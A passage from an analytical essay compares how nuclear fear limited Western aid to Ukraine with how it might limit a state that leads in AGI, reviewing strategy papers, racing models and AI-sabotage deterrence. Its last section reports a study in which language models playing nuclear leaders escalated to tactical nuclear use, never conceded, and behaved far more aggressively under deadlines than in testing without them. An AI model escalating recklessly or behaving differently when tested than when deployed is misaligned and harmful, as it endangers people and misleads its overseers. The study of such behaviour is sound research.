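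Earlier aid would probably have saved many Ukrainian lives and increased Russia's losses as it advanced. The evidence that it would have won the war is much weaker, at least after 2022. Allison reasonably dates the start of excessive caution to early 2023. By then the danger at Kherson had passed, and Russia had not retaliated outside Ukraine for HIMARS, Patriot or tanks. Within months, Storm Shadow had given Washington direct evidence of how Russia responded to missiles with the range of ATACMS. Washington still waited until May 2024 to let Ukraine fire shorter-range American weapons into Russia near Kharkiv, and until November to allow long-range strikes.

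### The instruments that fear limited most and least

The table ranks the main kinds of help by how much nuclear fear appears to have limited them. The rankings are judgements based on the comparisons above and the record of each decision.

| Instrument | Effect of nuclear fear | Best evidence | Main other cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO troops and air cover | Very large | Biden's and Cameron's own words; help for Israel against Iran | Casualties in a conventional war; war-weary voters |
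| Firing Western missiles into Russia | Very large | Stocks can't explain a rule about where to aim | Doubts about military value |
| Delivery of long-range missiles | Large, and very uneven between suppliers | Early American refusals; British and German choices | Small stocks; German politics |
| Fighter jets | Moderate | Late start of training | Time, money and maintenance |
| Western tanks | Moderate at first | Germany's refusal to act alone | Alliance politics |
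| Intelligence | Moderate at first, then small | Bans on targets in Russia, later loosened | Trump's negotiations |
| Shells and air defence | Small | Shortages continued after governments approved the aid | Factories |
| Money | Very small | Aid rose during the worst threats | Congress and national budgets |
| Sanctions | Very small | Exemptions for oil and gas | Energy prices and trade |

Western governments withheld troops entirely, but the rule against firing Western missiles into Russia is better evidence that nuclear fear changed policy. Leaders might have kept their armies at home even if Russia had not been a nuclear power, but it is hard to explain without nuclear fear why they would give Ukraine missiles and then forbid it to hit the depots in Russia that were supplying the attack. Concern for Russian civilians is an unlikely reason, because Washington let Ukraine fire the same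 missiles into occupied cities where Ukrainian civilians lived.

Fear had the least effect on financial aid and sanctions, although both did more than a single type of missile to determine how long each side could fight. Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves the day after Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto alert, and they gave Ukraine tens of billions of euros a year. The threats worked best against steps that Russia could see, that a particular government had to authorise, and that sent something across a border towards Russian soldiers or territory.

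## What is claimed for an AGI leader facing a nuclear power

Some writers on AI think that a state with a large enough lead in AI could escape the limit that Russia's nuclear weapons put on NATO. Others think it would face the same limit, even with better weapons. Most of these writers discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive work. That is a stronger assumption than AGI. An AGI leader is the state that gets AGI first or has far stronger AI than its rivals, and it might never develop superintelligence.

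The claims are easier to compare if we use each one to predict the course of the same war. Suppose a state with a secure second strike invades a non-nuclear neighbour, and the AGI leader backs the neighbour but has never promised to defend it. Few of the papers discuss Ukraine, so most of the predictions here are inferences from their arguments.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps and calls the boldest one the "dominance doctrine". Its followers expect AI to take over AI research, so that a small lead keeps growing. They expect the leader to turn that lead into new weapons that neutralise every opponent's defences at little cost. The argument fails if any of these steps fails. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI does much of the work people do now but produces no weapon that lets one state prevail over all others.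 An AGI leader would then simply be a richer and better-armed state, much as NATO is compared with Russia.

### An advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest claim in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. He expects superintelligence to work like billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, and to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would also automate physical labour. He thinks economic growth could then reach tens of percent a year, with factories building billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors.

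Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

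He extends the claim to nuclear weapons. He argues that better sensors could find mobile launchers and the quietest submarines, and that huge numbers of mouse-sized drones could slip into the rival's territory and sabotage its nuclear forces. Missile defences could then fire thousands of interceptors at each surviving missile. He concludes that the leader could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties".

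In the imagined war, the leader would have no reason to ration its help or forbid strikes on the invader's territory, because the invader's nuclear threats would be empty. The leader might not need to fight either. Once an American victory was clear, Aschenbrenner would offer China and other rivals non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules against spreading the technology. But until the leader had the new weapons and trusted them, it would be in the position NATO has been in since 2022.

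The Gulf War supports only part of this. It shows what a technological lead can do to a conventional army in open desert, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition never had to consider what an opponent facing defeat might do with them. Aschenbrenner bases the nuclear claim on forecasts of what superintelligence could invent. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical frictions would slow progress.

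### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, separates two advantages that Aschenbrenner treats as one. The first, subnuclear dominance, would let a state "project power widely and subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence". The second, a strategic monopoly, would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the leader's will.

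| | Subnuclear dominance | Strategic monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's nuclear deterrent | Still works | No longer works |
| Means of attack | A cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure; exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices; next-generation drones | A "transparent ocean" that reveals submarines; AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher; a "fog of war machine" that hides the leader's intentions behind elaborate deceptions |
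| Means of defence | None listed | A missile shield that stops the rival from striking back |

Hendrycks and colleagues add that some superweapons may be impossible to foresee. They also expect power to depend more on AI chips, because a country with many chips could run a large workforce of AI agents. This advantage is economic and belongs in neither column, but it would help a state achieve what either column describes.

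In the imagined war, a leader with a strategic monopoly could order the invader to withdraw. The prediction is less clear for a leader with only subnuclear dominance. That leader could give the invaded country drones good enough to stop the invading army, which would be a stronger version of what Ukraine's partners have done. The leader could also shut down the invader's power grid and railways with a cyberweapon. That would be an attack by one nuclear power on another, and it could plausibly meet two of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's 2024 doctrine, a critical threat to sovereignty and the disruption of a nuclear response.

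Some of the weapons in the middle column are therefore "subnuclear" only if the victim chooses not to respond with nuclear weapons. The definition does not explain why a state about to be subdued would hold back its nuclear weapons when they are the only force it has that still works. If such a state would use them, subnuclear dominance is another case of bounded superiority.

In the invented example of a state choosing how much of its strength to use, doubling the effectiveness of its forces raised the best share only from a fifth to two-fifths. If AI removed the rival's ability to retaliate, the state would do best to use all its strength. Drones and cyberweapons make forces more effective, but only the means in the right-hand column remove the rival's ability to retaliate.

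Hendrycks and colleagues do not want any state to seek a monopoly, although Amadori and colleagues count them among the dominance doctrine's proponents. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to stop any state that tries. A leader that kept control of a superintelligence would have its rivals at its mercy, and one that lost control would endanger everyone, so a rival has reason to act before the project is finished. It could begin with espionage and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on power plants and cooling systems, and finally fire missiles at data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and compare it to mutual nuclear deterrence.

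On this account, other states would have sabotaged the leader's project before the leader gained the monopoly that could end the imagined war. The leader could still be well ahead in ordinary military AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt. The war would also carry a new danger, because the invader could respond to help for its victim by attacking the leader's data centres.

### An upper limit on coercing a nuclear state

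Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* and explained their argument in an interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours. They argue that while deterrence lasts, it limits how far any state can coerce a nuclear one. Pressure on something the nuclear state cares about enough, such as its territory or the survival of its regime, raises the risk of nuclear escalation. Like Powell, they expect resolve to matter more than wealth in such contests.

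Their example is the United States and Russia. Winter-Levy says that the American economy is "like 15 times Russia's" and that its conventional forces are far superior, but that Washington still has limited leverage over Moscow. The ratio is slightly high, since World Bank figures for 2024 put the American economy at about $29 trillion, or about 13 times Russia's. Adjusted for purchasing power, the ratio is closer to 4 to 1. The error does not affect the argument, because NATO as a whole has a larger lead and its leverage over Moscow is also limited.

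AI would have to produce extraordinary economic growth to give the United States a larger advantage over Russia than it already has over North Korea. If the American economy grew by 30 percent a year and Russia's by 3 percent, the American economy would be about 130 times the size of Russia's after ten years. Winter-Levy says that the United States and South Korea together already have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still cannot coerce it on matters it cares about.

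North Korea is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it appears. It resisted American pressure for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, partly because it could shell Seoul and partly because China backed it. Winter-Levy also mentions Vietnam and the Taliban, who defeated a far more advanced United States without nuclear weapons. These cases support his doubts that technological superiority brings total dominance, but they also make it harder to tell how much nuclear deterrence contributes when a more advanced power fails.

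In the imagined war, Winter-Levy and Lalwani would expect the leader's help to be more effective than NATO's has been, but to stop short of threatening the invader's core interests. That limit would depend on how much the invader cared about the land, and the leader's wealth would not change it. They do not rule out new forms of pressure that get around nuclear deterrence, but they describe the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and information operations against nuclear states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

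In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib also think that deterrence would still protect a nuclear state from invasion, but they make a different prediction about wars like Ukraine's. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, they argue, because Americans did not have enough at stake to make a nuclear threat believable. They infer a general convention that nuclear powers neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons in proxy wars, and that the side with the stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win such wars. An AGI superpower could then "pick proxy fights with impunity". There would be more wars, but perhaps no greater risk of an all-out nuclear war, which is close to Snyder's paradox.

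This is the clearest prediction anyone makes for a war like Ukraine's, and it implies that the leader's side should win. But Russia has threatened nuclear use since the first day of its invasion, so the convention holds only partly at best. Goldstein and Salib mainly consider the state that is far from the fighting and cares less. In the imagined war, the nuclear power is fighting next door for land it wants, which makes its threats easier to believe. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's limit could therefore apply only to some proxy wars, depending on which nuclear power has more at stake.

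All these predictions depend on whether the rival's second strike survives. Winter-Levy and Lalwani list three ways to defeat it: destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the links through which leaders order a launch, or stop the missiles in flight. They doubt that AI will make any of them reliable soon. Seawater hides submarines, while decoys and netting hide launchers. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, and one surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome such obstacles. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) also takes the danger seriously. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, considers whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. The limit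 on coercion remains if the second strike survives; otherwise, Aschenbrenner's prediction follows. Neither side can settle this by argument, because the technology does not exist.

A leader might also be able to destroy most but not all of the rival's weapons. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that destroying 90 percent changes little, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States. American governments have long disagreed, holding that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes their threats more credible.

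In the invented example, the leader's best choice depends on which school is right. If AI reduced the loss from nuclear war only from 10,000 to 8,000, the leader should use a quarter of its strength instead of a fifth. If AI reduced the loss to 2,000, the leader should use all of its strength, although the loss would still be twenty times the value of the prize. Winter-Levy calls this a political question, not a technological one, and the answer would also depend on who was in office.

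Even a state that could disarm its rival might decide not to. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had a nuclear monopoly for some years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept a war of aggression. This is only moderate evidence of restraint, because the United States had about nine bombs in 1946, far too few to force a surrender.

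### What a decisive advantage would require

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and identify two other things that would have to be true. AI would have to improve military power extremely rapidly or suddenly, and it would have to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. Other states would keep up with their own projects if progress were gradual, and they could step in and stop a project if they saw early on where it was heading.

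They think AGI is less likely than superintelligence to meet these conditions. A state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, as countries did with steam power and electricity, and other states could do the same. An AGI leader in the imagined war would then be in NATO's position, with a larger economy and better weapons but the same reasons for caution.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani measure speed by how fast AI progress becomes military advantage relative to how fast threatened states adapt. A state that adapts more slowly than the leader advances goes through a "window of vulnerability", which tempts the leader to attack while it can. Some of these windows might be hard to see. Other states would notice sensors all over the ocean or a huge new missile shield, but they might not notice that an AI system had become much better at reading satellite pictures the leader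 already collected.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the two conditions count against racing. If superintelligence would cancel nuclear deterrence, a nuclear rival must see the project as a threat to its existence, and may decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories is the smaller risk. The leader avoids this danger only if the rival does not understand the stakes, the leader can keep an enormous project secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race. Katzke and Futerman add that any such attack would come before the project succeeded, because if the rival could still deter the leader afterwards, the leader would not have a decisive advantage.

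In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asks whether China would see things this way. He breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
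| China then attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a third world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

He uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. He gives several reasons why Beijing might expect this. American AI could quickly pull too far ahead to catch, a superintelligence could escape American control, and Chinese spies would probably see it coming. His main counterargument is nuclear deterrence. He thinks an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and that dozens of warheads might be left for retaliation.

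The 70 percent is his own judgement, not a poll of Chinese officials, and he notes that more influential people in China than in America doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. But the estimate is about what China would believe. A rival that fears being disarmed could attack early even if Aschenbrenner is wrong.

Delaney also distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which makes a state almost sure to get what it wants, from an *overwhelming* one, which lets it do so while losing almost nothing. The other authors mostly leave this distinction out. A leader with only a decisive advantage could be certain of winning and still lose a few cities. In the imagined war, it would have to decide whether the invaded country was worth losing even one city, and if it had never promised to defend that country, it would probably decide that the country was not.

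He lists proxy wars, sanctions and export controls among the ways a state might put pressure on an AI leader without attacking its data centres. So the imagined war could also have a different cause, with the rival invading as part of its response to the leader's AI programme. He thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leader, because Russia can't otherwise compete in AI.

### The racing model and its assumption of dominance

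Economists and game theorists have modelled the race itself. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the grimmest result. David Tan, a finance researcher, imagines two states that can each deploy AGI. The one that goes first is the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and p the chance that it is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend. If it isn't aligned, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The follower's share of the benefits is S. On average, the two can expect

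leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

The catastrophe term, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines. When a state compares leading with following, it cancels, and what remains is whether (1 − 2S)pV is larger than I. Each state therefore rushes to deploy as soon as

V > I / ((1 − 2S)p),

however terrible the catastrophe might be. But deploying is worth more than nothing to the leader only when V is greater than (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p). Between these two values, states race although they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this the "suicide region".

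Tan sets S at about zero because he assumes, without deriving it, that the first state with aligned AGI would dominate the other in every domain. The same assumption removes nuclear weapons from the model, since he says the AGI race, unlike a nuclear standoff, has no credible threat of a second strike.

The table shows what happens when the follower keeps more, using the invented inputs I = 1, D = 100 and p = 0.5.

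| Follower's share (S) | States race when V exceeds | Leader expects a gain when V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 102 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 136 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 170 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.5 | never | 204 |

The race is harder to stop than the assumption about S might suggest. If a follower's nuclear weapons guaranteed its independence and a quarter of the benefits, the two states would still race once AGI was worth four times its cost. Only a nearly equal split would change that. If the follower kept its second-strike capability, the winner would not take everything, but both states would still have a reason to hurry unless that capability also made the prize much smaller.

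Equally important, Tan treats waiting as following, so a state that holds back can expect its rival to deploy. If AGI is worth 50 and S is zero, the leader expects −26 and the follower −50, but both would get zero if neither deployed. Katzke and Futerman think each state would prefer restraint to racing if it could trust the other, so they put their hopes in verification. Tan says that his model starts once the race is under way. He says that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which starts before the race, the two states can cooperate if they fear misaligned AGI more than they value being first. Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

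Tan's result also changes if each state thinks its own AGI would be safer. Suppose a state gives itself a 50 percent chance of aligned AGI and its rival 40 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, letting the rival go first adds 10 to the expected loss from catastrophe, which is more than the cost of deploying. The state would rush to deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it, to keep the rival from going first. The size of the catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a larger one gives each state more reason to race.

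Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff. A state considering a nuclear first strike can avoid disaster by waiting, so the harm from disaster counts fully against attacking. With D = 100 and a 1 percent chance of a successful disarming strike, the prize would have to be worth 10,000 to justify the attack. A leader backing an invaded country is in the same position as long as the invader can retaliate. The comparison therefore implies that an AGI leader would be careful in the imagined war, for the reasons NATO has been, even while it was reckless in developing AGI.

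In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published in April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller warn that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is dangerous because it drives an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets to AGI first. In Tan's terms, the strategy raises what a follower can expect to keep, so waiting becomes less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller write for the United States, but a rival could copy their strategy. An AGI leader that backed an invaded country would then face an opponent that was harder to coerce with cyberweapons and drones as well as with the threat of nuclear war.

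## How far the Ukraine case carries over to AGI

Ukraine's partners limited some kinds of help much more than others, so an AGI leader can't draw one general rule from the war. For each kind of help, it would need to ask whether fear of escalation held NATO back and whether better technology would remove that fear. As before, the test case is an imagined war in which the leader backs a non-nuclear country that a nuclear power has invaded.

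### Four kinds of help

Few writers on AI have made this comparison in detail. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani use America's limited leverage over Russia to argue that AI would leave a similar limit in place, but they don't consider weapons, troops and intelligence separately. The last column of the table shows which inferences come from a named author, and the others rest only on the history of the war.

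| Kind of help | What happened in Ukraine | What an AGI leader might expect | Source of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms for the invaded country | Most weapons arrived, often late or with limits on where Ukraine could fire them | Plenty of arms, with limits on strikes into the invader's territory | Goldstein and Salib expect the leader's side to win; the limits are an inference from the war |
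| Direct force | NATO sent no combat units and shot down only drones, over its own territory | Great reluctance to attack the invader's troops, even with robots | Inference from the war |
| Intelligence | Washington moved from sharing troop locations to planning drone routes into Russia | The widest help, until the invader fears for its nuclear launchers | Inference from the war |
| Economic pressure | Russia lost money but kept its war aims | Larger losses for the rival, with little effect on its vital aims | Winter-Levy and Lalwani |

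Washington forbade Ukraine to fire American missiles into Russia because it feared Russia's nuclear weapons, not because missiles were scarce. An AGI leader could probably make far more weapons than NATO did, but if it feared the invader's nuclear weapons, it would have the same reason to set such a rule. It could also enforce the rule better. Software in an autonomous drone could block every target outside an approved area, much as the Pentagon modified HIMARS launchers so they couldn't fire long-range missiles. But the leader would then be involved in every strike its software allowed, and the invader could hold it responsible. Scholz refused to send Ukraine Taurus missiles partly to keep Germany from taking part in choosing targets.

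The AGI leader could avoid some of this by sending designs and factory software instead of finished missiles. When Ukraine built its own long-range weapons, Russia had no Western delivery to object to.

Robots would remove one reason for keeping an army at home, because fewer of a state's own people would die. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) suggest in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, that this might make states more willing to go to war. Russia did not retaliate when NATO shot down its drones over Poland, but those drones had entered NATO territory and nobody died. A Western robot brigade in Ukraine would have killed Russian soldiers, breaking the rule that nuclear powers don't attack each other's forces.

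Intelligence support was easier to expand in Ukraine than other kinds of help, and AI would probably improve it without the invader noticing. But the same tools can also find nuclear weapons. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation writes that radar satellites that might detect submarine wakes could also locate mobile missile launchers. An invader that saw the AGI leader find all its tanks might conclude that the leader would find its launchers next. Washington worried about a similar fear in Moscow when Ukraine attacked Russia's early-warning radars, but an AGI leader could cause that fear without any such attack.

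### Differences that would loosen the limit

An AGI leader might be much further ahead of its rivals than NATO is of Russia, or pull ahead much faster. Generous and colleagues argue that defence planning assumes weapons programmes and science will advance at the same pace, and that AI will change this. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Generous and colleagues are worried about American forces, but a lagging rival would also struggle to replace its submarines quickly if the leader learned to find them.

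Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, expects decisive leads in finding or hiding weapons to be "both fleeting and hard to assess in real time". He points to Ukraine, where both armies use decoys that copy the appearance, radar signature and heat of real equipment. He thinks AI will sometimes favour the side that searches and sometimes the side that hides. The war is good evidence that armies adapt quickly, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would adapt to an opponent whose science is decades ahead, because Russia and Ukraine have roughly similar technology.

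AGI could also end the shortages that held back aid when governments were willing to send it. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. In his missile defence example, a defender can't afford to keep up with an attacker if a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, it becomes the attacker who can't afford to keep up.

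Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold saving would be hard to reach. According to their accounts, the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by about half at one company and 70 percent at the other, or a factor of two to three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and assembly. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper, because a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Artillery shells need much less research, so AI would probably cut their cost by less.

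Even a smaller saving would let the leader supply the shells and interceptors that Ukraine lacked. But it would not change the decisions that came from fear, such as the refusal to send ATACMS in 2022.

Better estimates of the rival's intentions could matter more than extra weapons. In the invented example of a state choosing how much of its strength to use, a fivefold fall in the believed risk justified using all of it. But AI analysts would have had the same difficulty as human ones in autumn 2022, because the CIA's 50 percent estimate concerned a situation that had never happened, and Putin himself may not have known what he would do. Rehman warns that AI would also improve deception, for example by adding fake images to a satellite feed or imitating officials in the nuclear chain of command. A more accurate estimate might also show a greater danger than the leader had assumed, in which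 case the leader should do less.

Some pressure might not cross any recognised red line. Generous and colleagues write that nobody knows where states would draw red lines around AI, and that AI might make the origin of a cyberattack very hard to trace. The leader could exploit both. Russia's only publicly known response to American cyber operations in support of Ukraine was a warning. But unclear limits are also easier to cross by mistake. Generous and colleagues fear that AI-enabled pressure below the level of war could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps. Winter-Levy warns that anything resembling a cyberattack on a state's nuclear command systems could start a spiral of escalation.

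Defending the invaded country looks safer. Russia attacked Patriot batteries inside Ukraine but did not strike the countries that sent them, and cheap autonomous interceptors would mostly destroy missiles and drones. Such defenses are the clearest way an AGI leader could do more than NATO did at little extra risk. A missile shield over the leader's own territory would be more dangerous because it would threaten the rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and it would also be hard to hide. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

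### Differences that would tighten the limit

Russia could lose in Ukraine and still be a great power. A state that falls far behind in AI might expect to lose its independence, so it could accept more risk than Russia has. In the earlier example of Powell's formula for resolve, a government that valued backing down at −500 would accept a nuclear risk of about 6 percent. If it expected the leader to dictate to it afterwards, and so valued backing down at −5,000, it would accept about 50 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how the same small war could become far more dangerous if the rival saw it as part of the contest over AI.

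Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of how people have reacted to fear of a rising rival. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, so the examples also show that governments can live with such fears. Winter-Levy adds that a rival has reason for caution, because leaders know what a nuclear war would do to them, while nobody knows whether losing the AI race would be as bad.

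An AGI leader would also have more to lose at home than NATO has had. In the imagined war, the most valuable targets would be the data centres and laboratories that gave the leader its advantage. Generous and colleagues think a lead of several months could be enough to provoke strikes on them. Rehman notes that much American AI work is done by private companies outside secure government sites, which makes it easier to spy on or sabotage. He suggests that Washington publicly declare some laboratories off limits. By attacking such sites, a rival could hurt the leader without bombing a city, an option Russia has largely lacked against NATO. But Russia's restraint towards the supply depots in NATO countries suggests that a rival might spare data centres too, if it feared a direct war with the leader.

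The AGI leader might not believe its own AI. Lalwani asks how a president would react if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president could not test the report before acting on it. Claims about intentions would have the same problem. If an AI had told Biden in October 2022 that Putin was bluffing, only a nuclear strike could have proved it wrong, so Biden might reasonably have kept most of his limits on support for Ukraine.

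Third countries could still trade with the rival, as China and India have done with Russia. An AGI leader might be better able to discourage them if they depended on its AI services as much as Chinese banks depend on dollars. But Rehman points out that some companies publish their AI models for anyone to use, so a country the leader cut off could turn to those. A rival that sold oil or grain would also keep some customers whatever the leader did.

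### The example with more strength and more risk

The invented example can show the combined effect of a stronger force and a more dangerous rival. The state still chooses what share m of its strength to use, and the prize and the loss from nuclear war are unchanged. Suppose AGI makes the state's forces twice as effective but also makes each level of force three times as likely to cause a nuclear war.

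The increase in risk could come from the rival's own precautions. Pimpale expects a state that doubts its deterrent to build more weapons, shorten the time it takes to decide, and rely more on firing before an incoming warhead has landed. Winter-Levy adds that such a state might give lower-ranking officers authority to launch. These steps protect the deterrent and make accidents more likely. The threefold figure itself is a guess. With it, the state can expect

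100(0.2 + 0.8m) − 10,000(0.03m²) = 20 + 80m − 300m².

The best m is 80/600, or about 0.13.

| Case | Best share of strength | Chance of the prize | Chance of nuclear war | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 28% | 0.04% | 4 |
| Twice as effective | 40% | 52% | 0.16% | 16 |
| Twice as effective, three times the risk | 13% | 31% | 0.05% | 5.3 |
| Twice as effective, four times the risk | 10% | 28% | 0.04% | 4 |

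With three times the risk, the state uses a smaller share of its strength than it did before AGI, and its gain over doing nothing rises only from 4 to about 5.3. With four times the risk, AGI brings it no benefit.

In the original example, risk grows with the square of the force used. The fourfold case follows if risk depends on how much the force harms the rival rather than on how much effort the state makes, because forces that are twice as effective then create four times the risk at the same m. The same reasoning applies to any gain in effectiveness. Forces ten times as effective would create a hundred times the risk at the same m, and the state would use a tenth of its former share to get the same result as before.

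If the risk only tripled, by contrast, the limit would no longer apply to a state with a large enough lead. With forces ten times as effective, the state could be sure of the prize by using a fifth of its strength. The chance of nuclear war would be 0.12 percent and the net value 88.

The main question is whether the danger of escalation depends on how much the leader does or on how much its rival loses. The evidence from Ukraine mostly suggests that it depends on the rival's losses, since American estimates of nuclear risk were highest when the Russian army was retreating. That is bad news for an AGI leader that hopes to win by being stronger. But some evidence suggests that the leader's actions matter too. The United States limited visible steps such as missile deliveries more than it limited intelligence that helped Ukraine do similar damage. A leader whose help was harder to see might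 therefore be able to do somewhat more without provoking escalation.

### What AI advisers did in simulated crises

A leader with AGI would probably ask AI systems for advice in a nuclear crisis. To test how language models behave in such a crisis, Kenneth Payne, a defence scholar at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

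In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. They had 30 options, from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes randomly replaced a choice with a more extreme one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

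Nuclear threats rarely made the opponent back down. Payne could observe the effect of 268 nuclear-level actions, and the opponent de-escalated after 25 percent of them. When a model had crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use, the opponent de-escalated 18 percent of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting line, which they did in about 7 percent of choices. All-out nuclear war occurred in three cases. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by raising GPT-5.2's choices to a higher level of escalation.

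Press reports differ on what happened in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats, while Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, writes that at least one side used tactical weapons. Payne gives 95 percent for both threats and tactical use. The figure for tactical use may be too high, because it includes every action that he rates at 450 or more on his scale, and some of these are threats, such as a "Strategic Nuclear Threat" at 850. Jacobs also blames the models for the unintended escalations in 86 percent of games, but the simulation's random accidents caused them.

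Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, that he tried few kinds of crisis, and that newer models would soon replace the three he tested, as they have. The scoring rule is a bigger problem. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game. A model that refused to escalate therefore lost territory almost automatically. The rule also counted damage to military forces but gave no separate weight to civilian deaths. Under this scoring, a model could look reckless because it was playing the game well. Payne had no human players to compare the models with, although he cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

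The setting also differs from Ukraine because the two nuclear powers fought each other directly, with no third country to arm. The results therefore can't show how a model would advise a government on sending missiles to an ally. Still, the models usually pressed on, whereas Western governments often held back under Russian threats and Russia gave up Kherson.

The more useful finding for an AGI leader is that GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether it faced a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models and seldom went beyond nuclear signals. When the scenario set a time limit, it won six of eight games and crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in all of them. Payne suspects that its training had taught it restraint that weakened when it faced certain defeat, though he can't verify this without knowing how OpenAI trained it. An official who had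 tested the model only without a deadline would have wrongly expected it to be cautious under one.

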